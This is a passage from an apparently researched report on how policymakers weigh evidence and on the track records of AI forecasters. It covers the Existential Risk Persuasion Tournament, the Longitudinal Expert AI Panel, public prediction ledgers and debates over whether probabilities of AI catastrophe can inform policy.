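The same people took more notice of uncertainty when they had money to allocate. In another part of the experiment, 308 participants divided real funds among cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choices. When the evidence on cash transfers had wide margins of error, participants allocated 8.4 percentage points less of the money to cash transfers and 5.7 points more to research. They also responded better to uncertainty when shown each study's sample size than when shown the equivalent margin of error.

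### Mayors who paid for evidence

In the first experiment in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), 764 mayors and other municipal officials in Brazil estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores if they ran it locally. They could then trade tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States for the results of a real study. On average, they offered tickets worth about $36 for one result, and almost everyone offered something.

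After seeing a result, officials on average gave it about a third of the weight in their new estimate and their old opinion about two thirds. About 28% did not change their estimate, 15% moved away from the evidence and 13% moved past it. Some of these responses come from rounding, because officials could report their beliefs only in fairly large steps. There was little sign that they responded more to good news than to bad, which conflicts with Vivalt and Coville's result. The Brazilian study did not measure how certain officials were, and neither study is precise enough to resolve the conflict.

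The officials gave larger studies more weight, but not enough. One study had 1,420 participants and another had 130. If only sample size mattered, officials should have weighted the larger study 11 times as heavily as the smaller one, relative to their old opinions. They weighted it only 1.8 times as heavily.

A second experiment tested whether evidence changed policy. The researchers invited a random group of mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on trials of reminder letters to taxpayers, and 38% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, attending had raised the chance that a municipality sent such letters by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32%. Across all invited mayors, including those who didn't attend, the gain was about 4 points.

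This is the best evidence that telling officials about research can change what they do, but reminder letters are cheap and few people object to them. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that recommending the letters without citing any evidence might have worked as well. The mayors heard the findings from a municipal association they trusted and from well-known universities, and the experiment did not test whether a less familiar source would have had the same effect.

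### Cities that ignored their own trials

Officials often don't act on evidence even when they helped to produce it, which is when it should be most likely to persuade them. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials in 30 US cities. Each tested a small change to a letter or email, such as simpler wording on a notice about an unpaid fine. City staff had helped to design the trials, and political obstacles had been cleared in advance, but cities went on to use the tested version in only 27% of cases.

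The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the versions that had a clear positive effect and 25% of those that seemed to make things worse. They adopted more of the versions with larger effects (38% of the top third, against 17% of the bottom third), but with so few trials this difference could be due to chance.

Adoption depended on whether the city had already been sending the letter. Cities kept the new version in 14 of the 21 trials that changed an existing communication, but adopted the communication in only 6 of the 52 trials that introduced a new one, and usually sent nothing in the other 46. The same gap appeared within individual cities and for emails that cost almost nothing to send. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute it mainly to inertia, since an existing communication goes out anyway, while someone has to find staff and time for a new one.

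Academics and people who run such trials expected a gap of 11 percentage points between existing and new communications, but the actual gap was 55 points. When city employees were asked what would help them adopt successful ideas, they put leaders making adoption a high priority near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom. Some interviewees who had worked with the intelligence agencies' forecasts also wanted a powerful supporter more than further proof of accuracy.

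### What an adviser's past mistakes cost

The officials in all these experiments judged a number or a study, not an adviser's record. Psychologists have studied the effect of records mostly in the laboratory. In experiments that Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger published in 2000, people estimated the dates of historical events, saw an adviser's estimate and could then revise their own. They relied too much on their own estimates, but gave more weight to advisers who had proved accurate. They formed opinions of advisers quickly, and advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

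Some of that asymmetry is reasonable. Suppose a good adviser is right about 80% of the time on a certain kind of question and a poor one 60%. A correct forecast is only 1.33 times as likely to come from the good adviser, but a wrong one is twice as likely to come from the poor one. One mistake should therefore offset two to three successes, but it should not end the adviser's influence, because even the good adviser is wrong one time in five.

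Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported in 2015 that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. Officials may be reluctant to take such advice in the first place. In a 2019 study by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, US national security professionals gave less weight than members of the public did to advice described as coming from an algorithm, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

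There seems to be no published experiment measuring whether officials change their minds after seeing the scored records of AI experts. It would not be hard to run one in which all the officials read the same forecast from the same adviser, but half see the adviser's job titles and half see the adviser's past forecasts and scores. For now, the idea that published scores would make ministers listen to better forecasters of AI rests on studies of other people and other subjects.

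### Influence that outsiders cannot check

Forecasting researchers say their work already affects decisions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, makes some of the strongest claims. It says it has informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models' capabilities and advised senior US national security officials. It has also presented to or held discussions with the Congressional Budget Office, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI) and Britain's science and technology department.

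The institute says most of the details are confidential, which is plausible, since companies and security officials rarely let advisers describe their private discussions. It has shown case studies to its funders, but outsiders cannot tell whether any forecast changed a decision, which decision it changed, or whether the decision was better as a result.

One of its examples can be partly checked. Participants in a forecasting tournament on existential risk predicted that AI systems would soon get near-perfect scores on most existing benchmarks, and the tournament found that progress on those benchmarks would do little to settle disagreements about AI's impact. Coefficient Giving cited the tournament when it invited proposals for better benchmarks, and the institute says it was told that the results played a part in that decision. Anyone can confirm the citation, but not how much the forecasts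 influenced the decision. Coefficient Giving is also a funder, not a government, and has commissioned research from the institute.

Other supporters of forecasting are less confident. Spokojny (2022), in *Forecasting in Policymaking*, doubts that more precise forecasts will change the beliefs of officials who had no part in making them, and warns that officials could pick the ones they already agree with. He suggests asking forecasters how likely each policy option is to succeed, which would force officials to define success. But he expects officials to resent the intrusion, and notes that nobody has rigorously studied whether such conditional forecasts work. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said at the conference reported by Harvard Kennedy School that researchers should start with the questions policymakers care about instead of the academic literature.

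### Applying the results to AI risk

The Brazilian experiment gives a rough idea of how far a minister might move. Suppose a minister thinks some AI disaster has a 5% chance, and a respected adviser says 20%. If the minister gave the adviser's view the same one-third weight, the minister's estimate would rise to 10%. The real movement could well be smaller, because the Brazilian officials saw the measured results of finished trials, while an adviser on AI risk can offer only a judgement about something that has not happened. About a quarter of officials might not move at all.

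A published track record could make an adviser more persuasive, but officials would probably misread it. If ministers treat track records as the Brazilian officials treated sample sizes, they would give an adviser with five lucky forecasts too much credit compared with one who has a record of fifty. Vivalt and Coville's results suggest that showing the number of resolved forecasts next to the score, instead of relying on a margin of error, would partly correct this.

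If percentages make officials want more information, as in the hostage experiment, that caution could make them act too late. Waiting is sensible when the information will arrive next week, but evidence about AI risk may arrive only after the chance to act has passed, as the UN panel warned. An adviser who gives a minister a probability should therefore also say how long the minister can wait before deciding.

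Evidence from the American cities suggests that governments are more likely to act on a warning when it fits something they already do. A department that reviews its list of national risks every year can easily change a probability on it. A new licensing system for AI models would need staff, money and a law, so a convincing forecast could more easily fail to produce one. High stakes might help, because they attract the attention from leaders that city employees said they lacked. In Britain, Burnham's new Cabinet committee gives AI some of that attention.

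Slow feedback makes mistakes in weighing the advice harder to correct. A mayor who sends reminder letters can see within months whether more people pay their taxes, but a minister who trusts the wrong adviser about a disaster in the 2030s may leave office before learning of the mistake. If the disaster never happens, the minister's successors still won't know whether the adviser exaggerated the risk or the precautions worked.

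## Who has predicted AI progress well so far?

Officials can already check some forecasts about AI, because the dates for many of the shorter-term ones have passed. Most groups of forecasters underestimated how fast AI systems would improve, superforecasters by more than AI experts, while several heads of AI companies predicted too much too soon. The records are still short, though, and much of the difference between the groups comes from a few questions.

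### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to threats to humanity's survival, because feedback comes slowly and it is hard to find short-run events that indicate long-run outcomes. Later that year, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which gave argument as much weight as scores. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, many of whom specialized in particular threats such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics.

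The tournament ran from June to October 2022 in four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of their own kind, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the forecasters, so on distant questions the organisers scored people on how well they predicted other participants' answers.

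The two groups' final forecasts differed widely. These are the median forecasts for 2100 from the full report, which the institute published with *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
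| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% (AI experts) |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |

AI experts in a forecasting tournament thought extinction caused by AI was about eight times as likely as superforecasters did, and months of paid argument hardly narrowed the gap. Neither group was necessarily being stubborn, because they heard arguments but received almost no new evidence. The tournament closed a month before ChatGPT came out. They also argued before any of their forecasts had resolved, so the tournament couldn't show whether a bad score would have changed their minds.

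### Scoring the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later happened. Three are scores on standard tests for language models, and the fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

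| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups did badly. On the olympiad question alone, the experts' forecast had a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' had 0.95. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

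The experts' lead is also less impressive than it looks, because all four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models. If the results were independent, multiplying their probabilities would make them about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. An official who had trusted the two groups equally should then strongly prefer the experts on AI progress. If the results amount to a single surprise, the ratio is only between 2 and 4.

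Experts on climate technology were less accurate than superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress than superforecasters, but only the AI specialists were more accurate as a result. They may have understood their subject better, or they may have been optimistic about their own field during a period of fast progress.

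Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Experts and superforecasters both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Yet individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, which were to assume nothing would change and to extend the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it did not beat the trend either. The choice of questions somewhat favored the simple methods, since many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, an official who hears a forecast from an AI policy adviser should ask what the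 trend alone would predict. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, which makes them a higher standard than the trend.

The institute found no correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

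### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute began asking a larger group about AI almost every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, say they wanted the prominent experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. The panel (LEAP) is therefore the nearest thing to a direct test of AI policy advisers. It began with 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. By the summer of 2026 the panel had reached its tenth round, on AI's possible benefits for health and wealth, described in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

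Murphy and colleagues found little difference between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. Individuals differed far more. About half of the total variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. If a minister hears very different forecasts from an economist and a computer scientist, their professions probably aren't the reason. The median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, who were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

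The institute's early report that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 was misleading. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each description of progress in 2030. Someone who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would have answered 23%, even if they saw no chance of a majority choosing it. The institute then changed its wording, but an official who had read only the first version would not have known that the 23% was a forecast of the panel's opinions rather than of AI progress.

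### How far the same people moved

In its first round, the panel forecast how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The institute repeated the question in April and May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the forecasts of people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

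| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These shifts are small on average. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and the rest stayed within one level of where they started. But the most common forecast among superforecasters rose between 2025 and 2026, from AI being comparable to a "technology of the decade" (level 7) to a "technology of the century" (level 8).

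In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than the experts did. They later closed about half of that gap, and on some questions they came to expect faster progress than the experts. Their median date for AGI was 2047 and the experts' was 2050, assuming that most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

We can't tell how much the scoring contributed to the change between the two surveys. The institute published the superforecasters' poor results on AI in September 2025, between the surveys, but AI also improved a great deal in those nine months, and everyone on the panel could see that. To separate the two causes, the institute would have needed a group that followed the news but never saw the scores. We also can't say whether +0.20 or +0.39 was the right amount without knowing what panellists had expected to see by 2026.

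### The panel's forecasts against events

Three of the panel's shorter-term forecasts can already be compared with what happened.

| Question | Median expert forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score in 2026 on a hard programming test | 14% | At least 33% |
| Longest software task AI can do with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 | 10% chance | Solutions in September and November 2026 |

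The programming forecast proved too low almost immediately. The panel answered in November and December 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the score the median expert had forecast for the end of 2030. But a reader commented that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. The panel's forecast of 14% was therefore only about three problems too low, and a small set of problems can make progress look more sudden than it is.

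The second question uses a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's "time horizon" is the length of software task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. While the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours.

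Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December would mean doubling about every seven months. That was METR's long-run estimate in 2025, but the pace had since sped up to doubling about every 130 days, according to the AI Prophecy Index, a website that tracks AI forecasts. If the 80% record had kept to that faster pace, it would have reached nearly 6 hours. So the panel seems to have predicted less progress than the recent trend implied, as the 2022 participants did.

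The panel's median is very likely too low, since the record was already within 20 minutes of it with more than seven months left. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, puts the best public models at up to 27 hours for 50% success on newer and harder tasks, so the figure can't be compared directly with a forecast about 80% success.

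### The Millennium Prize forecast

The third question, which drew the widest disagreement, was whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In August and September 2025, the median expert put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. A quarter of the experts thought the chance by 2030 was at least 50%, and another quarter thought it was 10% or less.

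On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and the communities behind the proof-checking language Lean verified it.

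The event happened quickly and then happened again, which suggests that the 10% forecast was too low, though one occurrence alone would not show that. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year and the panel thought a solution was equally likely at any time before then, its forecast implied only about a 5% chance of a solution by 20 November 2026. Forecasters seem to have still been slow to adjust after September. Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI, as saying that a week before the proof forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved in 2035.

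Panellists' written reasons suggest that they disagreed partly about whom to believe. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. Many with low forecasts dismissed such statements from companies. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious. Hassabis had a commercial interest in sounding optimistic, but he knew about unpublished work and was much closer to the truth. His deadline passed in about July 2026, but a rival company announced a solution two months later.

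The forecast's outcome may still depend on whether the question requires a prize award or only a solution. *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2026) calls the Riemann hypothesis the "most classical and compelling" of the problems, but the institute has not yet awarded the prize. It wants mathematicians to understand the proof and broadly accept it, and a computer check alone does not meet its rules, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). The institute must also wait at least two years after a solution is published before making an award. Many panellists gave low forecasts for 2027 and 2030 for this reason. They will look right about 2027 if the question requires an award, even though AI has done what the question was meant to detect. But the question's wording suggests that a solution is enough, in which case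 they were wrong within about a year.

All three forecasts erred in the same direction, but they are among the panel's most noticeable results. Most of the panel's questions, such as how much electricity AI will use in 2030, won't be resolved for years, and a fair score would have to include them.

### A crowd that expected fast progress

People who expected faster progress did better in a survey of forecasts for 2025. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, helped run the survey and ranked 413 forecasters. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their combined forecast was about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The median participant expected machines to surpass people at every cognitive task by 2030, while LEAP's experts later gave a median of 2050 for a somewhat less demanding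 version of AGI.

The survey's results do not show that the 2030 date is right. Participants who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. The questions also covered only a year, so a forecaster could do well by extending the latest trend without knowing what happens after that. And the participants chose to take part, probably because they already followed AI closely.

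Among the project's own staff, Jonas Vollmer came 10th and Thomas Larsen 16th. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st overall, but 8th among the 138 people who, like him, made their forecasts before OpenAI announced its o3 model. These are good results for named people who publish forecasts about AI risk, but the project reported only staff who had agreed to share their names, and their colleague Eli Lifland ruled on the questions and chose the scoring method. Lifland kept his own forecasts anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason. All three named forecasters had their worst result on a benchmark where they expected too much progress, whereas the panel usually expected too little.

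### Public ledgers of AI forecasts

Readers can also look up a particular person in a public ledger, a website that collects well-known people's predictions and marks them right or wrong, usually without their involvement.

Despite its title, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) contained only 11 predictions on 4 September. Five had settled, and one of those had come true. Three of the four misses came from heads of AI companies. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by then, and Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The ledger covers the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be extreme, and extreme predictions usually fail. One success in five is therefore weak evidence of how well these people forecast in general.

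The ledger publishes a rule for judging each prediction, links to archived evidence and uses two AI models to check its verdicts. These are good practices, but they don't ensure that the rule fits the prediction. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The ledger marks this prediction about ability as a miss because the number of American radiologists grew. Hinton's timing was probably wrong, but a system could outperform radiologists while hospitals went on hiring them.

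The ledger lists only one success, which is Yudkowsky's prediction, in a disagreement with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025. But Yudkowsky had only put the chance at 16% or more, and Christiano had put it at 8%. Yudkowsky deserves the better score, but given his stated minimum, he could have thought that AI would probably not win gold in time. Listing his forecast as a hit makes it look more confident than it was, and the same forecast would have been listed as a miss if AI had won gold a year later.

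The predictions on such a list can also change. In mid-August the AI Forecast Ledger had 12 predictions, but one of them, about AI agents earning revenue, was missing from the September list. That prediction was still open, so removing it did not affect the score, but an official would want to know that nobody can quietly remove a failed prediction. The September list also had no prediction about research mathematics. When news of the Riemann proof arrived, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) linked it to the olympiad prediction, which had been settled for months, and to one about AI passing every human test.

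The AI Prophecy Index has more predictions, 56 in the spring of 2026, but they come from only three people: Carl Shulman, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ajeya Cotra. All three have argued that AI could soon transform the world, so the index can't be used to compare their record with that of sceptics. It uses AI to help with grading and advises readers to check the sources before relying on an assessment. Some of the grading is generous. Aschenbrenner predicted that big technology companies would earn more than $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026, and the index confirmed this by adding up the total cloud revenue of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, much of which has nothing to do with AI. Other entries are not forecasts, such as the statement that no major AI company has promised a fixed share of its computing power to safety work.

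Neither of these two ledgers prominently names the people who run it, so readers can't easily tell whether those people have a stake in the result. With other ledgers, readers can see a leaning in the rules. Boys Who Cried AI's *Methodology & scope* allows predictions about AGI and similar events if their date has passed and they proved wrong, or if their author has retracted them. It also allows some prominent predictions that are still open. A collection built this way will contain many failures however well AI forecasters do as a group.

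Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report, which grades its own predictions, has the longest of these records. It made 69 forecasts between 2018 and 2025, of which 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones. The 48% can't be compared with the AI Forecast Ledger's 20%. The forecasts came without probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. A 48% success rate would mean Benaich was far too cautious if he had thought each prediction had a 30% chance, but overconfident if he had thought each had an 80% chance.

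### Changing one's mind in public

On 13 November 2026, a week before the Riemann proof, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics, which he could see without anyone scoring his forecasts.

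Cotra's revision is more closely tied to keeping score. She works at METR, and in January 2026 she forecast the longest time horizon AI would reach by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Within weeks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, nearly ten months earlier than she had expected. In March she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours, according to the AI Prophecy Index. The year had barely begun, so no one else had judged her forecast wrong, but she had written down a number and a date, which made the surprise hard to explain away.

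Cotra may have revised her forecast too far. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours, on a measure close to the one she was forecasting, is much nearer to her first forecast than to her second. The comparison isn't exact, because METR had switched to harder tasks and the figure covers only public models. If the comparison holds, an adviser who had ignored the early result would have ended up with the better forecast. According to the index, Cotra had already moved her timelines earlier twice because AI kept advancing faster than she expected, so she could reasonably have suspected that she was underreacting again. Patel's new forecast has a date but no probability, so its accuracy will be harder to judge in 2030.

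## Can a good short-run record show whose view of catastrophic AI risk to trust?

The forecasts that can be scored so far are mostly about how fast AI improves. Ministers also want to know how likely AI is to cause a disaster, and a good record of forecasting AI progress is only weak evidence that an adviser is right about that. In the 2022 tournament, people's short-run accuracy had no correlation with their views on long-run risk. Even if advisers were scored on forecasts of disasters, it would take a very long time to tell the good ones from the bad, because disasters are rare.

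### What twenty quiet years would prove

Suppose one adviser puts the chance of an AI disaster at 1% a year and another puts it at 5%. The first gives a year without a disaster a 99% chance and the second gives it 95%, so each such quiet year favours the first adviser by about 1.04 to 1. After twenty quiet years the odds are (0.99/0.95)²⁰, or about 2.3 to 1. An official who initially trusted the two equally should then be about 70% confident in the first adviser's figure, which is not enough to justify ignoring the second. Reaching odds of 10 to 1 would take about 56 quiet years. A single disaster would favour the second adviser by 5 to 1, enough to offset about 39 quiet years.

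This assumes that the risk is the same every year. An adviser who expects danger only when AI systems are much more capable can reasonably say that years without a catastrophe before then prove nothing. Forecasts of extinction caused by AI are even harder to test, because people can score them only if humanity survives. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast of such an extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. If humanity reaches 2100, that will favour the superforecasters over the experts by only 1.03 to 1.

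NASA had a similar problem with the Space Shuttle. Price (2024) recalls in *Big bang, low bar* that its management put the risk of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000 launches, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The shuttle's first 24 flights all returned safely, a record that slightly favoured the managers' figure, by about 1.3 to 1. Then Challenger exploded on the 25th, which favoured the engineers' figure by 1,000 to 1.

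Such differences barely affect the Brier score. In a quiet year, the adviser who said 1% scores 0.0001 and the one who said 5% scores 0.0025, a gap of 0.0024. On an ordinary question, an adviser who says 70% instead of 60% about something that happens improves their score by 0.07, about as much as the gaps from 29 quiet years combined. If a leaderboard mixes the two kinds of question, ranks will depend almost entirely on the ordinary ones.

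### The case against AI risk probabilities

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

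One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes, but neither is much of a guide to whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. Another way is to reason from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they know how the frequency of impacts varies with an asteroid's size. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and the institutions around it will develop.

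That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and an official who trusts it because of a good track record is assuming that the skill carries over to AI extinction. Predicting elections well doesn't show skill at predicting alien landings, and Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction is almost as far from anything forecasters have been scored on. The forecasts also vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

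They also use a thought experiment to show how hard exaggeration can be to detect. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. An official would need on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of telling them apart by their Brier scores. A logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, would reduce that to about a hundred million.

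The trillion is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so differences in luck outweigh the difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, most of their forecasts would be identical and cancel out. On the essay's other assumptions, roughly 80,000 shared questions would then be enough, and only about 800 of them would need to concern events with a true chance below 1%. Researchers could perhaps collect 800 such questions about floods, coups and industrial accidents, but not about AI catastrophes, so they would still have to assume that skill at forecasting one kind of rare event carries over to the other.

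Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published probabilities are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks or take up forecasting. They add that scoring rules encourage unsure forecasters to report the high end of their range. This second point is weaker, because someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should say about 5%, which is the right number for calculating expected harm. That forecast looks high only if we expected the geometric mean of the two, about 0.3%.

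Their objection is mainly about legitimacy. They don't mind companies or academics using such forecasts, but they think a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify it to those who lose out. For example, a ban on openly releasing powerful AI models would place a large burden on people who use them, and telling those people that experts guessed 3% would not do much to justify it.

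### Deciding without an agreed number

A minister who refuses to use a probability still has to decide. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster costing £1 trillion. If the minister cares only about the expected cost, the safeguard is worth buying when the chance of the disaster is above 0.2%, so turning it down means acting as if the chance is lower, even if nobody has stated a number. Ezra Karger, who helped to run the 2022 tournament, said in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), that congressional hearings on AI already rest on the assumption that the risks are large enough to matter. He thinks stating the numbers at least lets people see where they disagree.

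Price similarly argues that risk management in general often has to rely on imprecise and disputed probabilities when doing nothing is one of the choices. He also argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower the probability at which it deserves attention. So he puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss the risk, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want restrictions. No track record could settle this disagreement, because it is about whether wrongly dismissing the risk would be worse than imposing unnecessary restrictions.

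Price's principle could justify almost any precaution against a disaster that is terrible enough, however unlikely. He replies that people's estimates of the risk from AI are far from tiny. But Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody should rely on those estimates, so his reply won't persuade them.

Their own position has a similar weakness. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and a reader commented that this is also a confident claim about something they consider too uncertain to forecast. They have a stronger case for policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. The £1 billion safeguard doesn't quite meet that standard, but it would be worth buying at either the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3%, so the minister would not need to know which group was right. If a measure were worth buying only when the risk was above 1%, the decision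 would depend on which group the minister trusted, and a short-run record would offer little help in choosing.

A third approach is to ask advisers how much they know as well as what they expect. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), written for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the example of a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. You might estimate the chance of rolling a star at one in three, but you have firm evidence for only one star in six, and up to four sides could have one. Lohn proposes splitting an adviser's confidence into evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. An adviser who answers 25%, 75% and 0% is claiming to understand the risk fully. One who answers 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6% knows almost nothing, but both might report a 25% chance because the ratio of evidence for to evidence against is the same.

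A minister could reasonably treat these two advisers differently, for example by paying for more research after hearing the second. Lohn suggests asking each adviser how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. But nobody could score the answers, so an adviser could overstate their knowledge as easily as they could overstate the risk.

### Looking for earlier signs

If advisers can't be scored on the catastrophe itself, they might be scored on earlier events that would make it more or less likely. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for such events by bringing together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. They debated online and in video calls, where each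 had to summarise the other side's view.

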